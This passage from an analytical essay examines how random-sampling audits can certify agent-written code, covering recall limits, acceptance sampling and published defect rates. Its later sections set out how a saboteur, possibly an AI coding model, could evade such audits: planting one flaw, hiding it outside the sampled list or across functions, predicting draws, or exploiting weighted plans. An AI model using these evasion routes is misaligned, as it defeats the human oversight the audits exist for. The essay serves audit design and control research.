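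An auditor can avoid this result only by making an assumption that connects the two pools, such as that the detector catches 80% of all flaws because it did so on a test set. The limit would then depend on whether the flaws in this code base resemble those in the test set, which the auditor cannot check from the flagged pool either.

It might also seem wasteful to fix a random sample in advance. An adaptive auditor could choose each function in light of what the earlier ones revealed, and stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that this saves little. They make two demands of an audit:

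- If the unflagged pool contains m or more flaws, the audit certifies "fewer than m" with probability at most δ.
- If the pool contains no flaws, the audit does certify "fewer than m" with probability at least 1 − β.

Without the second demand, an audit could satisfy the first by never certifying anything. Any audit that meets both must inspect, on average, at least

(1 − β − δ) × N/m

unflagged functions when the pool is flawless. Here N is the size of the unflagged pool. The audit may be adaptive or use randomness, and it may inspect the whole flagged pool for free.

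The proof extends the comparison of two collections. Suppose the audit inspects T functions in a flawless pool. Now imagine a second pool, identical except that m functions chosen at random are flawed. If none of those m is among the T inspected, the audit inspects the same sound functions in the same order in both pools, stops at the same point and issues the same certificate, which is false for the second pool.

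Each of the T inspected functions has an m/N chance of being one of the m chosen functions, so the chance that the audit inspects any of them is at most mT/N. The audit certifies the flawless pool with probability at least 1 − β, so it falsely certifies the second pool with probability at least 1 − β minus the average of mT/N. Under the first demand, this probability can be at most δ, and rearranging gives the lower bound.

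The proof also shows why it helps so little to choose each inspection based on earlier results. In a flawless pool, the auditor gets the same clean result from every inspection and so learns nothing about where to look next. If one of 95,000 functions is flawed, the same is true until the auditor inspects that function.

With β and δ both at 5% and a pool of 100,000, any audit needs at least 90,000 inspections on average to rule out one flaw, while a simple random sample needs 95,000. To rule out ten flaws, the figures are 9,000 and 25,887, and to rule out 100, they are 900 and 2,952. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari conclude that the simple random sample is optimal up to a constant factor, here about three.

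Most of that factor comes from a rough step in the proof. The figure mT/N counts a set of inspections twice if it hits two of the m flaws, which matters more as m grows. For an audit that always certifies a flawless pool, the exact probability can replace this figure. Each further inspection reduces the risk of a false certificate by less than the one before, so inspecting many functions in some runs and few in others cannot lower the average risk. A simple random sample therefore achieves the minimum risk.

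The theorem covers audits whose certificates hold no matter where the flaws are. An auditor who reliably knows where a flaw could be might do better by inspecting those places at a higher rate, but the certificate would then depend on that knowledge.

### Certifying recall

Recall is harder to certify than a low number of misses, because when flaws are rarer, the same number of misses is a larger share of them. In an example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit limits the misses to 0.5% of the collection, which certifies only that recall is at least 50%.

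The direct method takes a random sample of flawed functions and counts how many the detector had flagged. As in the earlier table of stopping points, certifying 80% recall at 95% confidence takes at least 14 flawed functions, and with 14 the detector must have flagged every one. If recall is below 80%, the chance that it flagged all 14 is below 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13, the limit is 5.5%, which is too high for 95% confidence. Certifying 95% recall takes at least 59 flawed functions, just as ruling out a 5% rate of flaws takes at least 59 clean ones.

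Flawed functions are expensive to collect at random. The auditor has to draw from the whole code base, and getting 14 takes about 14 divided by the prevalence:

- At a prevalence of 1%, about 1,400 random draws.
- At 0.1%, about 14,000.
- At 0.01%, the formula gives 140,000, more than the number of functions. The code base has only ten flawed functions, so the auditor could never collect 14.

The test with 14 functions also has low power. A detector that catches 95% of flaws will catch all 14, and so pass, only 49% of the time (0.95¹⁴). Under Lewis and colleagues' rule, which requires catching 45 out of 50, the same detector passes 96% of the time, but collecting 50 flawed functions at 1% prevalence takes about 5,000 draws. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) calculate in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that estimating recall to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence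 requires roughly 385 relevant documents. At 1% prevalence, finding that many means reading about 38,500 documents, which they call prohibitively expensive in many settings.

The auditor can instead combine a full review of the flagged pool with a sample from the unflagged pool. Suppose the detector flags 5,000 functions, of which four are flawed, and the auditor samples 300 of the other 95,000 and finds no flaws. At 95% confidence, as many as 942 of the unflagged functions could still be flawed, so the auditor can certify only that the detector caught at least 4 of 946 flawed functions, a recall of about 0.4%. The detector may have caught every flaw, but a sample of 300 is too small to show it.

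To certify 80% recall with four flaws found, the auditor has to show that the detector missed at most one. That means ruling out two or more misses among 95,000 functions, which takes a clean sample of about 74,000. The cost depends heavily on how many flaws the detector found:

| Flaws found in the flagged pool | Most misses allowed for 80% recall | Clean sample needed from the 95,000 |
|---|---|---|
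| 800 | 200 | 1,406 |
| 80 | 20 | 12,630 |
| 8 | 2 | 60,002 |
| 4 | 1 | 73,758 |
| 1 | 0 | 90,250 |

In the top row, the required sample is almost the same size as for the direct method at 1% prevalence. Both methods need larger samples when flaws are rarer, because the direct method needs enough flawed functions in its sample and the other method has to rule out a smaller number of misses.

If the code base contains exactly one flaw, recall is either 0% or 100%, so a recall target of 80% is equivalent to a target of 100%. Suppose the detector flags the flawed function and a reviewer confirms it. Recall is then 100%, but the auditor doesn't know that this was the only flaw. To certify even 51% recall, the auditor would have to show that the detector missed nothing, because one missed flaw would put recall at 50%.

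Suppose nobody finds a flaw in either the flagged pool or the sample. This is the result a software company would most like to see, but it leaves the lower limit on recall at zero unless the auditor inspects every function. If the code has no flaws, recall is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. When code has very few flaws, an auditor can therefore at best set an upper limit on the number missed.

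### The same limit in software testing

Engineers met this problem decades ago when they tried to prove that safety-critical software almost never fails. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

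Testing resembles drawing a sample, with hours of operation in place of functions. By the rule of three, t hours without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/t per hour, so showing a rate below one in a billion takes three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar figure by a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, they find that the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

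t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the odds that it will run another 1,000 without failure are even. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require observing a billion such hours first. A strong prior belief in the system's reliability can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief, which the engineers have to justify by other means.

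In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, which means a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. One failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

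Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. They fitted a simple trend to data from six programs and estimated how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be removed. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Proving that joint failures are rare enough would take as long as testing the whole system. An auditor who multiplies the miss rates of two code detectors also assumes that their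 misses are independent.

Inspecting code has one advantage over testing it, because the number of functions is finite. In the running example, ruling out a single flaw takes 95,000 inspections, which is too many for most human teams but far less work than a million years of testing.

The cost of an inspection can also fall. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, kept their earlier main conclusion but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on how much evidence one can afford, and by then cheap computers had made far longer simulated tests possible. More of the doubt then concerned the test equipment, including whether it could reliably tell a correct output from a wrong one. The same may happen with code audits. If an AI reviewer becomes cheap enough to inspect all 100,000 functions, sampling error disappears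 and the result depends entirely on whether the reviewer recognises the flaw.

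## What can sampling establish about ordinary defects in agent-written code?

A sample of a few hundred functions can show quite reliably whether a batch of code has too many ordinary defects, though it will almost certainly miss a single flaw. Manufacturers have long judged batches of goods this way, using a method called *acceptance sampling*. Statisticians at Bell Labs developed it in the 1920s, when Western Electric was making too much telephone equipment to inspect every unit.

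### How acceptance sampling works

The inspector judges a *lot*, a batch of similar items that passes or fails as a whole. The inspector draws n items at random and rejects the lot if more than c of them are defective, where c is the *acceptance number*. *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from the handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives two ways to choose n and c. The inspector can look them up in published tables, or can pick a low defect rate at which a lot should nearly always pass and a high one at which it should nearly always fail, then solve for the n and c that fit both.

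The low rate is the *acceptable quality level*, or AQL. Under the U.S. federal sampling rules in *7 CFR Part 43*, a lot exactly at this level passes about 95% of the time. A lot at the high rate usually has a 10% chance of passing, according to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*. A certificate at 95% confidence allows such a lot only a 5% chance of passing.

The chance that a lot passes, plotted against its true defect rate, is the plan's *operating characteristic curve*. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the highest tolerable rate and then drop to zero, but only inspecting every item achieves that. These are points on the curves of two plans that both rule out a 1% defect rate at 95% confidence:

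| True defect rate | 300 items, no defects allowed | 473 items, one defect allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Allowing one defect in a larger sample lets more good lots pass. To pass at least 95% of the time, a lot can have at most about one defective item in 5,800 under the first plan, or one in 1,300 under the second. Distinguishing between two similar defect rates requires a much larger sample. A plan that passes 95% of lots with a 0.5% defect rate but only 5% of lots with a 1% rate must sample about 3,100 items and allow up to 22 defects.

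The published tables can mislead a buyer because they start from the AQL. For a lot of 3,200 items and an AQL of 1%, the standard plan is to sample 125 items and accept the lot if no more than three are defective. A lot with 5% defective items would still pass about 12% of the time. An auditor who wants a certificate should therefore start from the defect rate they want to rule out.

### The case for sampling agents' pull requests

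In July 2026, tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* proposed using this method for code review. It describes a team whose agents opened 40 pull requests in a week. The team reviewed the six that changed payment code, skimmed a few others and merged the rest once the automated tests passed. A team that reviews whatever looks important doesn't know what defect rate it is accepting, and wouldn't notice if the rate doubled.

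Under the proposal, a lot is the output of one workflow, such as a week's updates to outside software packages, because mixing workflows would combine processes with different defect rates. The team sets a tolerated defect rate for each kind of output. The article's suggested rates are 4% for cosmetic problems in generated documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions.

The most important part of sampling is the response to a failed batch. If 3 of 50 sampled pull requests are defective, people review the rest of the batch, because fixing only those three would leave most of the defects in place. They also audit the workflow's recent merged work, because they use the sample to judge the process that produced the batch.

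This argument is sound for ordinary defects, but it combines two conclusions that need different evidence. A random sample can be used to estimate an upper limit on the number of defects in the batch it came from, however the agents produced that batch. The result applies to later batches only if the agents' process stays the same, and a new model or a changed prompt could alter that process.

Small batches make this a practical problem. If a reviewer reads 10 of the 40 pull requests and finds no defects, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than nine of the other 30 are defective. Inspecting 300 pull requests at ten a week would take 30 weeks. The result would be an average over that period, during which the team might have changed models more than once.

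### How often agents' code is defective

The largest count of defects comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, in which Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) made by five AI coding tools in 6,299 public GitHub projects up to March 2026. They ran automated code checkers on each changed file before and after the commit, and attributed a new problem to the commit if it was on a line the commit had changed.

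By this measure, 9.1% of commits introduced at least one problem. Most of the problems only made the code harder to maintain. About 1.7% of commits introduced a security problem, and 0.55% introduced a correctness problem, such as using an undefined variable. Two of the researchers reviewed 99 reported problems by hand and judged about 86% to be real. The checking tools also miss many defects because they detect only certain patterns.

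*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 agent pull requests from popular projects, the same number Duma and colleagues used, with 4,027 from humans. Among those with code in three common languages, 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans' contained a pattern that suggests a vulnerability, such as a password written into the code.

Kraishan also searched the messages of later commits to the same file for signs that a project had undone a change. Such signs appeared within 90 days of merging for 11.5% of the human pull requests, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin, another coding agent. These differences support tianpan.co's advice to keep workflows in separate lots.

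Two other studies of public projects also suggest that agents cause no more bugs than people:

- Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, traced bug fixes in Python projects back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people. The agents' were slightly less likely to have introduced a bug, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant.
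- *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at the last commit to a file before a human fixed a bug in it. That commit came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. This is weak evidence, since the last commit may not have caused the bug and the count leaves out bugs that agents fixed.

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) found the opposite with a scanner for code that hides failures, for example by catching an error and carrying on. The scanner reported 0.435 serious findings per file in 955 AI-written files, compared with 0.242 in 955 human-written files of similar size and language. Parris designed it around a pattern he already suspected in AI code, so the result applies to that pattern and not to defects in general.

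Laboratory tests use newer models but give them unusually risky tasks. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) has 80 tasks with hidden security tests. Among the programs that worked, 6% of Claude Opus 5's and 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed a security test, as did about a third of those from two agents built on small models. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, favouring those with large fixes in large projects. The best of six agents, Claude Fable 5, produced working and secure code on 25.1% of the tasks. Such tests are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often everyday code is insecure.

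Careful use of agents can also produce very reliable code. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) compared ten standard Linux programs with versions that agents had rewritten from the manuals under human supervision, testing both with large amounts of random input. The new versions were typically at least as reliable as the originals. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to hang.

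No single defect rate fits all this code. The field studies mostly cover agents from 2025 and early 2026, and they define defects differently. But most of the rates are high enough for a small sample to detect.

### What a few hundred inspections can detect

If a company's code had one of these rates, a random sample of 300 commits or pull requests would give:

| Defect | Rate | Expected in 300 | Chance of finding none |
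|---|---|---|---|
| Any problem found by a checker (Liu and colleagues) | 9.1% | 27 | practically zero |
| Pattern suggesting a vulnerability (Kraishan) | 2.9% | 9 | 0.01% |
| Security problem (Liu and colleagues) | 1.7% | 5 | 0.6% |
| Correctness problem (Liu and colleagues) | 0.55% | 1.6 | 19% |

Code with any of the first three rates would almost always fail a plan that rules out a defect rate of 1%, and it should. The team would then have to improve the code or openly tolerate a higher rate.

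A sample also gives an estimate of the defect rate. If 27 of 300 items are defective, the true rate is probably between 6% and 13%. If 5 are defective, the range is about 0.5% to 4%, which is wide relative to the estimate of 1.7%. Comparing two monthly samples of 300 would usually reveal a doubling from 9% to 18%, but would usually miss one from 1.7% to 3.4%.

The rates in the table come from automated tools, which can check every commit without sampling. Human inspection is more useful for the defects those tools miss. Rahman and colleagues found that standard code checkers raised a relevant warning for only 15% of insecure programs, and for 12% of secure ones.

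Suppose a detector this poor sorted the code base of 100,000 functions, 1,000 of them flawed. It would flag about 12,000 functions, including 150 flawed ones, and miss the other 850. A random sample of 300 unflagged functions would contain about three flawed ones on average, and finding three would be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the detector had missed more flaws than it found. When defects are this common, an elusion test like this one can expose a bad detector in about 50 hours, at ten minutes per function.

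### Choosing the item

A 1% defect rate means very different things for lines, functions and pull requests. If each line independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a defect, a pull request of 60 lines has a 0.6% chance of being defective, and one of 495 lines has a 4.8% chance. Kraishan's data show a similar effect. Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people's, and 9.5% of Claude Code's contained a suspicious pattern. The difference in suspicious patterns between Claude Code and people was much smaller per line.

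An auditor could make a certificate look better by sampling smaller units. A clean sample of 300 lines rules out a 1% defect rate among lines, but at a rate just below that, about 39% of 50-line functions would still contain a defect. Lines are also hard to judge on their own. Many vulnerabilities are missing checks, so there may be no defective line to find.

A function is usually large enough to judge and small enough to read quickly. But a reviewer who reads functions separately may miss defects that appear only when several work together. A pull request comes with a description of the change's purpose, which makes it easier to tell whether the code does its job. It is a natural item to sample when judging an agent's work, but a poor one for certifying a finished code base, because later changes may have fixed or removed the code.

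Pull requests also vary greatly in how long they take to read. Reading 300 of them means reading 18,000 lines if each has 60 lines, and almost 150,000 if each has 495.

The auditor also has to decide whether to count defective items or defects. The federal sampling rules allow an AQL in either form, as a percentage of defective items or as defects per 100 items. For code, the two can differ greatly. Liu and colleagues found 28,931 correctness problems in only 1,650 commits, an average of about 18 per commit.

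### When one agent repeats one mistake

Those 18 problems per commit are evidence that defects cluster. Undefined variables or references account for 82% of the correctness problems, and one forgotten definition can produce a warning everywhere the name appears.

Defects also cluster across separate pieces of work. When Rahman and colleagues had models write several programs for the same task, for 86% of the insecure programs, every other attempt by the same model at the same settings was also insecure. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, and the model explained only 6%. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) likewise found that agents introduced a small set of recurring weaknesses in security-related pull requests (*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*).

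Agents introduce some defects by copying the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Insecure examples lowered the share of secure solutions by 35.4 percentage points on average. When asked to explain their vulnerable code, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project.

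Clustering can make a sample much less informative than its size suggests. Suppose the 100,000 functions came from 10,000 pull requests of ten functions each, and an auditor picks 30 pull requests at random and reads all 300 functions in them. In the worst case, an agent's mistake appears in every function of the pull request. If 1% of pull requests are affected, 1% of functions are flawed, but the sample is clean 74% of the time, compared with 5% for 300 functions picked independently. The auditor has in effect inspected only 30 independent items, so a clean result rules out only defect rates above 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

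Most cases are less extreme. For a sample of n functions in groups of m, survey statisticians estimate the number of independent draws that would be equally informative as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how strongly defects cluster within a group, from 0 (defects are independent) to 1 (either every function in a group is defective or none is). With 300 functions in groups of ten and a ρ of 0.2, the sample estimates the defect rate about as precisely as 107 independent functions would. Because the formula is about the precision of an estimated rate, it is only a rough guide to which defect rates a clean sample rules out.

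An auditor can avoid the problem by drawing functions at random from the whole code base. The certificate then holds no matter how the defects cluster, because the earlier calculations don't depend on where the defects are. But the 300 functions would come from almost 300 different pull requests, and the reviewer would have to understand the context of each.

For the same reason, published defect rates may be less precise than they look. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that half the agent pull requests in one collection came from 22 of its 2,807 projects. Kraishan's agent data also come from 2,807 projects. He limited how many human pull requests each project could contribute but describes no such limit for agent pull requests, so a few projects could strongly affect the agents' rates.

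Repetition also helps the auditor, because finding one copy of a mistake can lead to the others. If an agent has made the same mistake in 500 of the 100,000 functions, a random sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one. Once a reviewer recognises the mistake, the team can search the code base for the same pattern and fix the other copies.

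## Does it matter that the flaw was placed on purpose?

Finding one copy of an ordinary mistake often leads to the others, because nobody chose how many there would be or where to put them, whereas a saboteur chooses both. Choosing the number helps the saboteur a great deal, but choosing the location does not help against a uniform random sample.

### Why a good hiding place is no help

Suppose m of N functions are flawed, and the auditor then draws n functions in such a way that every set of n is equally likely. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − m, n) of them contain only sound functions, so

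P(the sample misses every flaw) = C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

The chance that a random sample includes a flaw depends on how many flaws there are, but not on where they are. If the auditor draws 3,000 of 100,000 functions, a single flaw has a 3% chance of being in the sample, whether it is in the payment code or in a function that nobody has opened for years. An author who knows the code base perfectly, and also knows the sample size, cannot lower that chance by moving the flaw.

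No plan with 3,000 inspections does better than selecting functions with equal probability when the code's author knows the plan. Under any plan, the functions' selection probabilities add up to 3,000 over the whole code base, so they average 3%. If they are unequal, at least one function has a probability below 3%, and the author can put the flaw there.

The certificates in the earlier sections already account for deliberately placed flaws. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat the items and their labels as fixed and only the draw as random, so their guarantee holds for every arrangement of the missed items, including the one an enemy would pick. A code author who wants to get a flaw past the audit has to exploit something other than its placement.

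### One flaw is enough

A saboteur can most easily exploit m, the number of flaws, by planting only one. As calculated earlier, a sample of 3,000 functions misses a single flaw 97% of the time, and the resulting certificate that the code has at most 98 flaws is still true.

The author also chooses how harmful the flaw is. This makes a limit of 98 flaws almost useless for estimating the damage from sabotage, because a single planted flaw could be the worst its author could devise. The limit is more useful for ordinary defects, since most mistakes are minor and their average severity is fairly stable.

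### Code that is not on the list

An author can also put the flaw outside the sampling frame, where no sample can reach it, however large.

This happened with XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, investigated why remote logins on a test machine had become slightly slower and found a backdoor in the two newest releases. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing useful work on the project and had become one of its maintainers.

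If an auditor had drawn a random sample from a list of every function in the project's public source repository, the backdoor would not have been on the list. Part of the code that installed it was only in the release packages, and the rest was in files that looked like test data. A certificate based on that sample could have been correct about the listed functions even though the released program contained a backdoor.

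Agent-written software has the same gaps. A list of functions leaves out build scripts, configuration files and data, and usually the outside packages the program depends on. To close these gaps, the auditor should start from the finished product and list everything that can affect how it behaves. The agents that wrote the code should not compile the list, because whoever controls it can hide things from the auditor by leaving them out.

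A complete list requires a larger audit. If outside packages add 400,000 functions to the company's own 100,000, a sample of 3,000 has only a 0.6% chance of including a single flaw, and ruling out one flaw at 95% confidence takes 475,000 inspections. The auditor could cover only the company's own code, but the certificate should then state that it excludes the packages.

### Flaws that no single function contains

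The calculations so far assume that each flaw sits inside one function, but some flaws exist only in a combination of functions that are each sound on their own. For example, one function may rely on another to check its input, while the other assumes that the check has already happened. Such gaps are a common accidental defect, but an author could also create one deliberately.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that their certificates are meaningful only if relevance is a fixed property of each item and someone can check it. A combined flaw doesn't meet this condition, because none of the functions involved is flawed on its own. A perfect reviewer could read all 100,000 functions one at a time and pass every one, and the auditor would then certify that the code had no flaws.

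Suppose the reviewer would notice the flaw if all the functions involved were in the sample. If the flaw involves two functions, the chance that a random sample of n out of N functions includes both is roughly (n/N)². For a sample of 3,000 out of 100,000, that is 0.09%, and for a flaw involving three functions the chance falls to 0.003%. To have a 95% chance of including both functions of a pair, the auditor would have to sample about 97,500 of the 100,000.

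Sampling pairs of functions instead of single functions would almost certainly miss a flawed pair, because there are almost five billion pairs. It is more practical to sample groups, each made up of a function and every function it calls. If a flaw involves a function and one that it calls, a sample of 3,000 groups has at least a 3% chance of including both, which is no worse than the chance of sampling a flaw in a single function. But each group takes longer to inspect than a single function, and functions can also affect each other through shared data or settings, so the certificate covers only the kinds of combination that fit inside one group.

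### Draws that the author can predict

The formula also assumes that the author places the flaw without knowing which functions the auditor will draw. An author who knows the whole sample can place the flaw outside it. One who knows half of a sample of 3,000 can reduce the auditor's chance of drawing the flawed function from 3% to about 1.5%.

Ticket checks on public transport show how much inspectors can lose by being predictable. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) calculates that inspectors should check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, they would check one trip in 20. A passenger who never bought a ticket would then pay as much in fines, on average, as an honest passenger pays in fares.

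Munich's figures roughly matched this formula. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests one reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. The inspectors also took too little account of differences in when and how often people travelled. The overall rate of checks was about right, but the checks were not random for habitual fare dodgers, the people they most needed to catch.

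It is safest to freeze the code before generating the random numbers, and to use a source that the agents writing the code can neither read nor influence. If agents can still edit the code after the draw, they can change it in response. The auditor should also keep a record that lets others confirm how the draw was made, because an auditor who can secretly repeat the draw can avoid an unwelcome result.

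### Code that changes in response to audits

Agents keep writing code after an audit, and they may know its results. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari discuss a milder version of this problem, in which honest designers use an audit to improve a search. The old results cannot then certify the new search, because even a pass or fail carries information about where the missed items were. The designers need a fresh sample or a correction for repeated testing, planned in advance.

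A fresh random sample works against a hostile author too. Suppose the author knows exactly which 3,000 functions the last audit covered. If the next audit draws another 3,000 uniformly from all 100,000, a flaw in any function still has a 3% chance of being selected, so knowing the earlier sample doesn't help the author. It does help if the auditor skips functions that have already passed to save work. The author can then add a flaw to one of those functions knowing it won't be checked, unless every changed function becomes eligible for selection again.

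Changing the code after an audit also weakens the certificate. If an audit certified at most 98 flaws and agents then rewrite 5,000 functions, the limit rises to 5,098 until someone samples the rewritten functions. Agents could rewrite that many within days.

The best schedule for repeated inspections is harder to find. Avenhaus uses inspections of nuclear and chemical facilities to show that the best schedule depends heavily on what the inspected party learns as the inspections proceed. A company that tells its agents the result of every audit may therefore need a different schedule from one that keeps the results secret.

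### Sampling the risky code more heavily

Most security teams would concentrate on code that handles passwords, payments or outside data, where a flaw could do the most harm, rather than choose functions uniformly. Suppose a team classifies 5,000 of the 100,000 functions as risky, inspects all of them, and samples 2,000 of the other 95,000.

If 80% of flaws are in the risky part, this plan reaches a given flaw slightly more than 80% of the time, while a uniform sample of the same size, 7,000 functions, would reach it 7% of the time. For ordinary defects, the team can check the 80% figure against past experience.

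An author who knows the plan will put the flaw in the other part, where the chance of selection is 2,000 in 95,000, or 2.1%. That is less than a third of the chance under uniform sampling. The 80% figure comes from past flaws, when nobody was trying to avoid the audit, so it isn't a reliable guide to where this author will put the next one.

| Where the flaw is | All 5,000 risky functions and 2,000 others | Uniform sample of 7,000 |
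|---|---|---|
| In the risky part 80% of the time | 80% | 7% |
| In the risky part 5% of the time | 7% | 7% |
| Always in the other part | 2.1% | 7% |

The weighted plan therefore does better as long as the author puts the flaw in the risky part more than 5% of the time, which is that part's share of the code base. A model that sabotages code without having studied the audit, or one that can achieve its aim only in the payment code, would probably exceed this low threshold. The plan does badly only against an author who knows about it and for whom a flaw elsewhere in the code would also be useful.

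Weighting also changes what a clean sample can certify. At 95% confidence, a clean uniform sample of 7,000 shows that the code base contains at most 41 flaws, which could be anywhere. A clean weighted sample shows only that there are at most 140, but all of them would be in the less risky part, because the reviewer has inspected everything else. Both limits depend on the reviewer recognising every flaw. Which limit is more useful depends on how much harm a flaw in the less risky part could do.

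### What inspection games add

Researchers have studied this choice since the 1960s, when they began to analyse how to verify arms control treaties. In the handbook chapter *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) describe the general problem as an extension of a statistical hypothesis test to cases where the inspected party can manipulate the data. The inspector has to allow for that manipulation when designing the test.

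The simplest version for code has an author who plants one flaw and an auditor who can afford n inspections. Let p be the probability that the auditor inspects a particular function, v the value to the author of an undetected flaw there, and c the cost to the author of getting caught. The author's expected gain is

(1 − p)v − pc

The author chooses the function where this is highest. If v and c are the same for every function, that is the function with the lowest p. The auditor can then improve the plan by moving some inspections to it from functions with a higher p, and can repeat this until every function has the same p, which is n/N.

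*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) analyzes the case of unequal stakes. One example is a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The hospital commits to a random audit plan, and an employee who knows the plan chooses which violation to commit. Except in some extreme cases, the best plan makes all the targets that the hospital sometimes audits equally attractive to the employee. The targets it never audits are those where even an unaudited violation would gain the employee too little.

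The same rule shows how heavily to weight the risky functions. Suppose again that the auditor can afford 7,000 inspections, that getting caught costs the author nothing beyond the lost flaw, and that the auditor wants to make the author's best option as poor as possible. The sampling rates then depend on how much more a flaw is worth to the author in the risky part:

| Value of a flaw in the risky part, relative to elsewhere | Share of the 5,000 risky functions to inspect | Share of the other 95,000 to inspect |
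|---|---|---|
| The same | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 52% | 4.6% |
| 10 times | 90% | 2.6% |
| 100 times | 99% | 2.2% |

If a flaw in a risky function is worth even twice as much as one elsewhere, inspecting about half of the risky functions is justified. If it is worth at least ten times as much, inspecting all 5,000 is close to the best plan. In the arms control models Avenhaus reports, inspectors should likewise make more effort where illegal actions are more profitable, and violations are concentrated there too.

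But the weights should depend on how much a flaw in each place is worth to the author, which the auditor has to guess. If the auditor assumes a tenfold difference in value and the author would gain equally from a flaw anywhere, the flaw has a 2.6% chance of being selected instead of 7%. In many programs the difference in value may be smaller than it looks, because minor functions run with the same permissions as important ones. Weighting makes more sense when the system strictly limits what the less risky code can reach.

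Reviewers also differ in what they can judge. *Audit Games* allows only one audit at a time, and *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors, each of whom can examine only some of the targets. A company with few reviewers who understand cryptography may not be able to sample cryptographic code at the rate calculated from the simpler model.

The auditor can safely publish the plan as long as the draw stays secret. Blocki and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the audit probabilities, in line with the computer security principle that a system should not depend on a secret design. In their model, the auditor also does better by committing to a plan in advance. If the auditor would be embarrassed to publish the 2.1% in the earlier example, the plan was probably relying on secrecy.

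A low chance of selection can be enough to deter someone who has a lot to lose. In a model of treaty verification, Avenhaus shows that a state will comply if the probability of detection is greater than

d / (d + b)

where d is its gain from an undetected violation and b its loss from a detected one. At a 3% chance of detection, the loss must be more than 32 times the gain. At 7%, it must be more than 13 times. A human programmer who risks prison may well face such odds. It is less clear what would count as a loss for an AI model. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that it catches, but this deters the model only if it cares about such consequences and expects them.

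Punishment also harms the auditor. *Audit Games* assumes that this harm grows with the severity of the punishment, since a hospital that punishes its staff harshly may have a fearful and less productive workforce. A company that withdrew a coding model over every suspicious function would have a similar problem, especially if many of the suspicions were false.

Most of these results assume that inspecting the right place reveals the violation. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies for agents who respond strategically, but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem. This is a large part of the difficulty with disguised code, because a reviewer can inspect the sabotaged lines and still miss the flaw.

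### How parties can game discovery

E-discovery also has an adversary, because the party searching the documents often benefits if the search misses some. In *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022) examine how such a party could manipulate a technology-assisted review, from the choice of training documents to the final validation.

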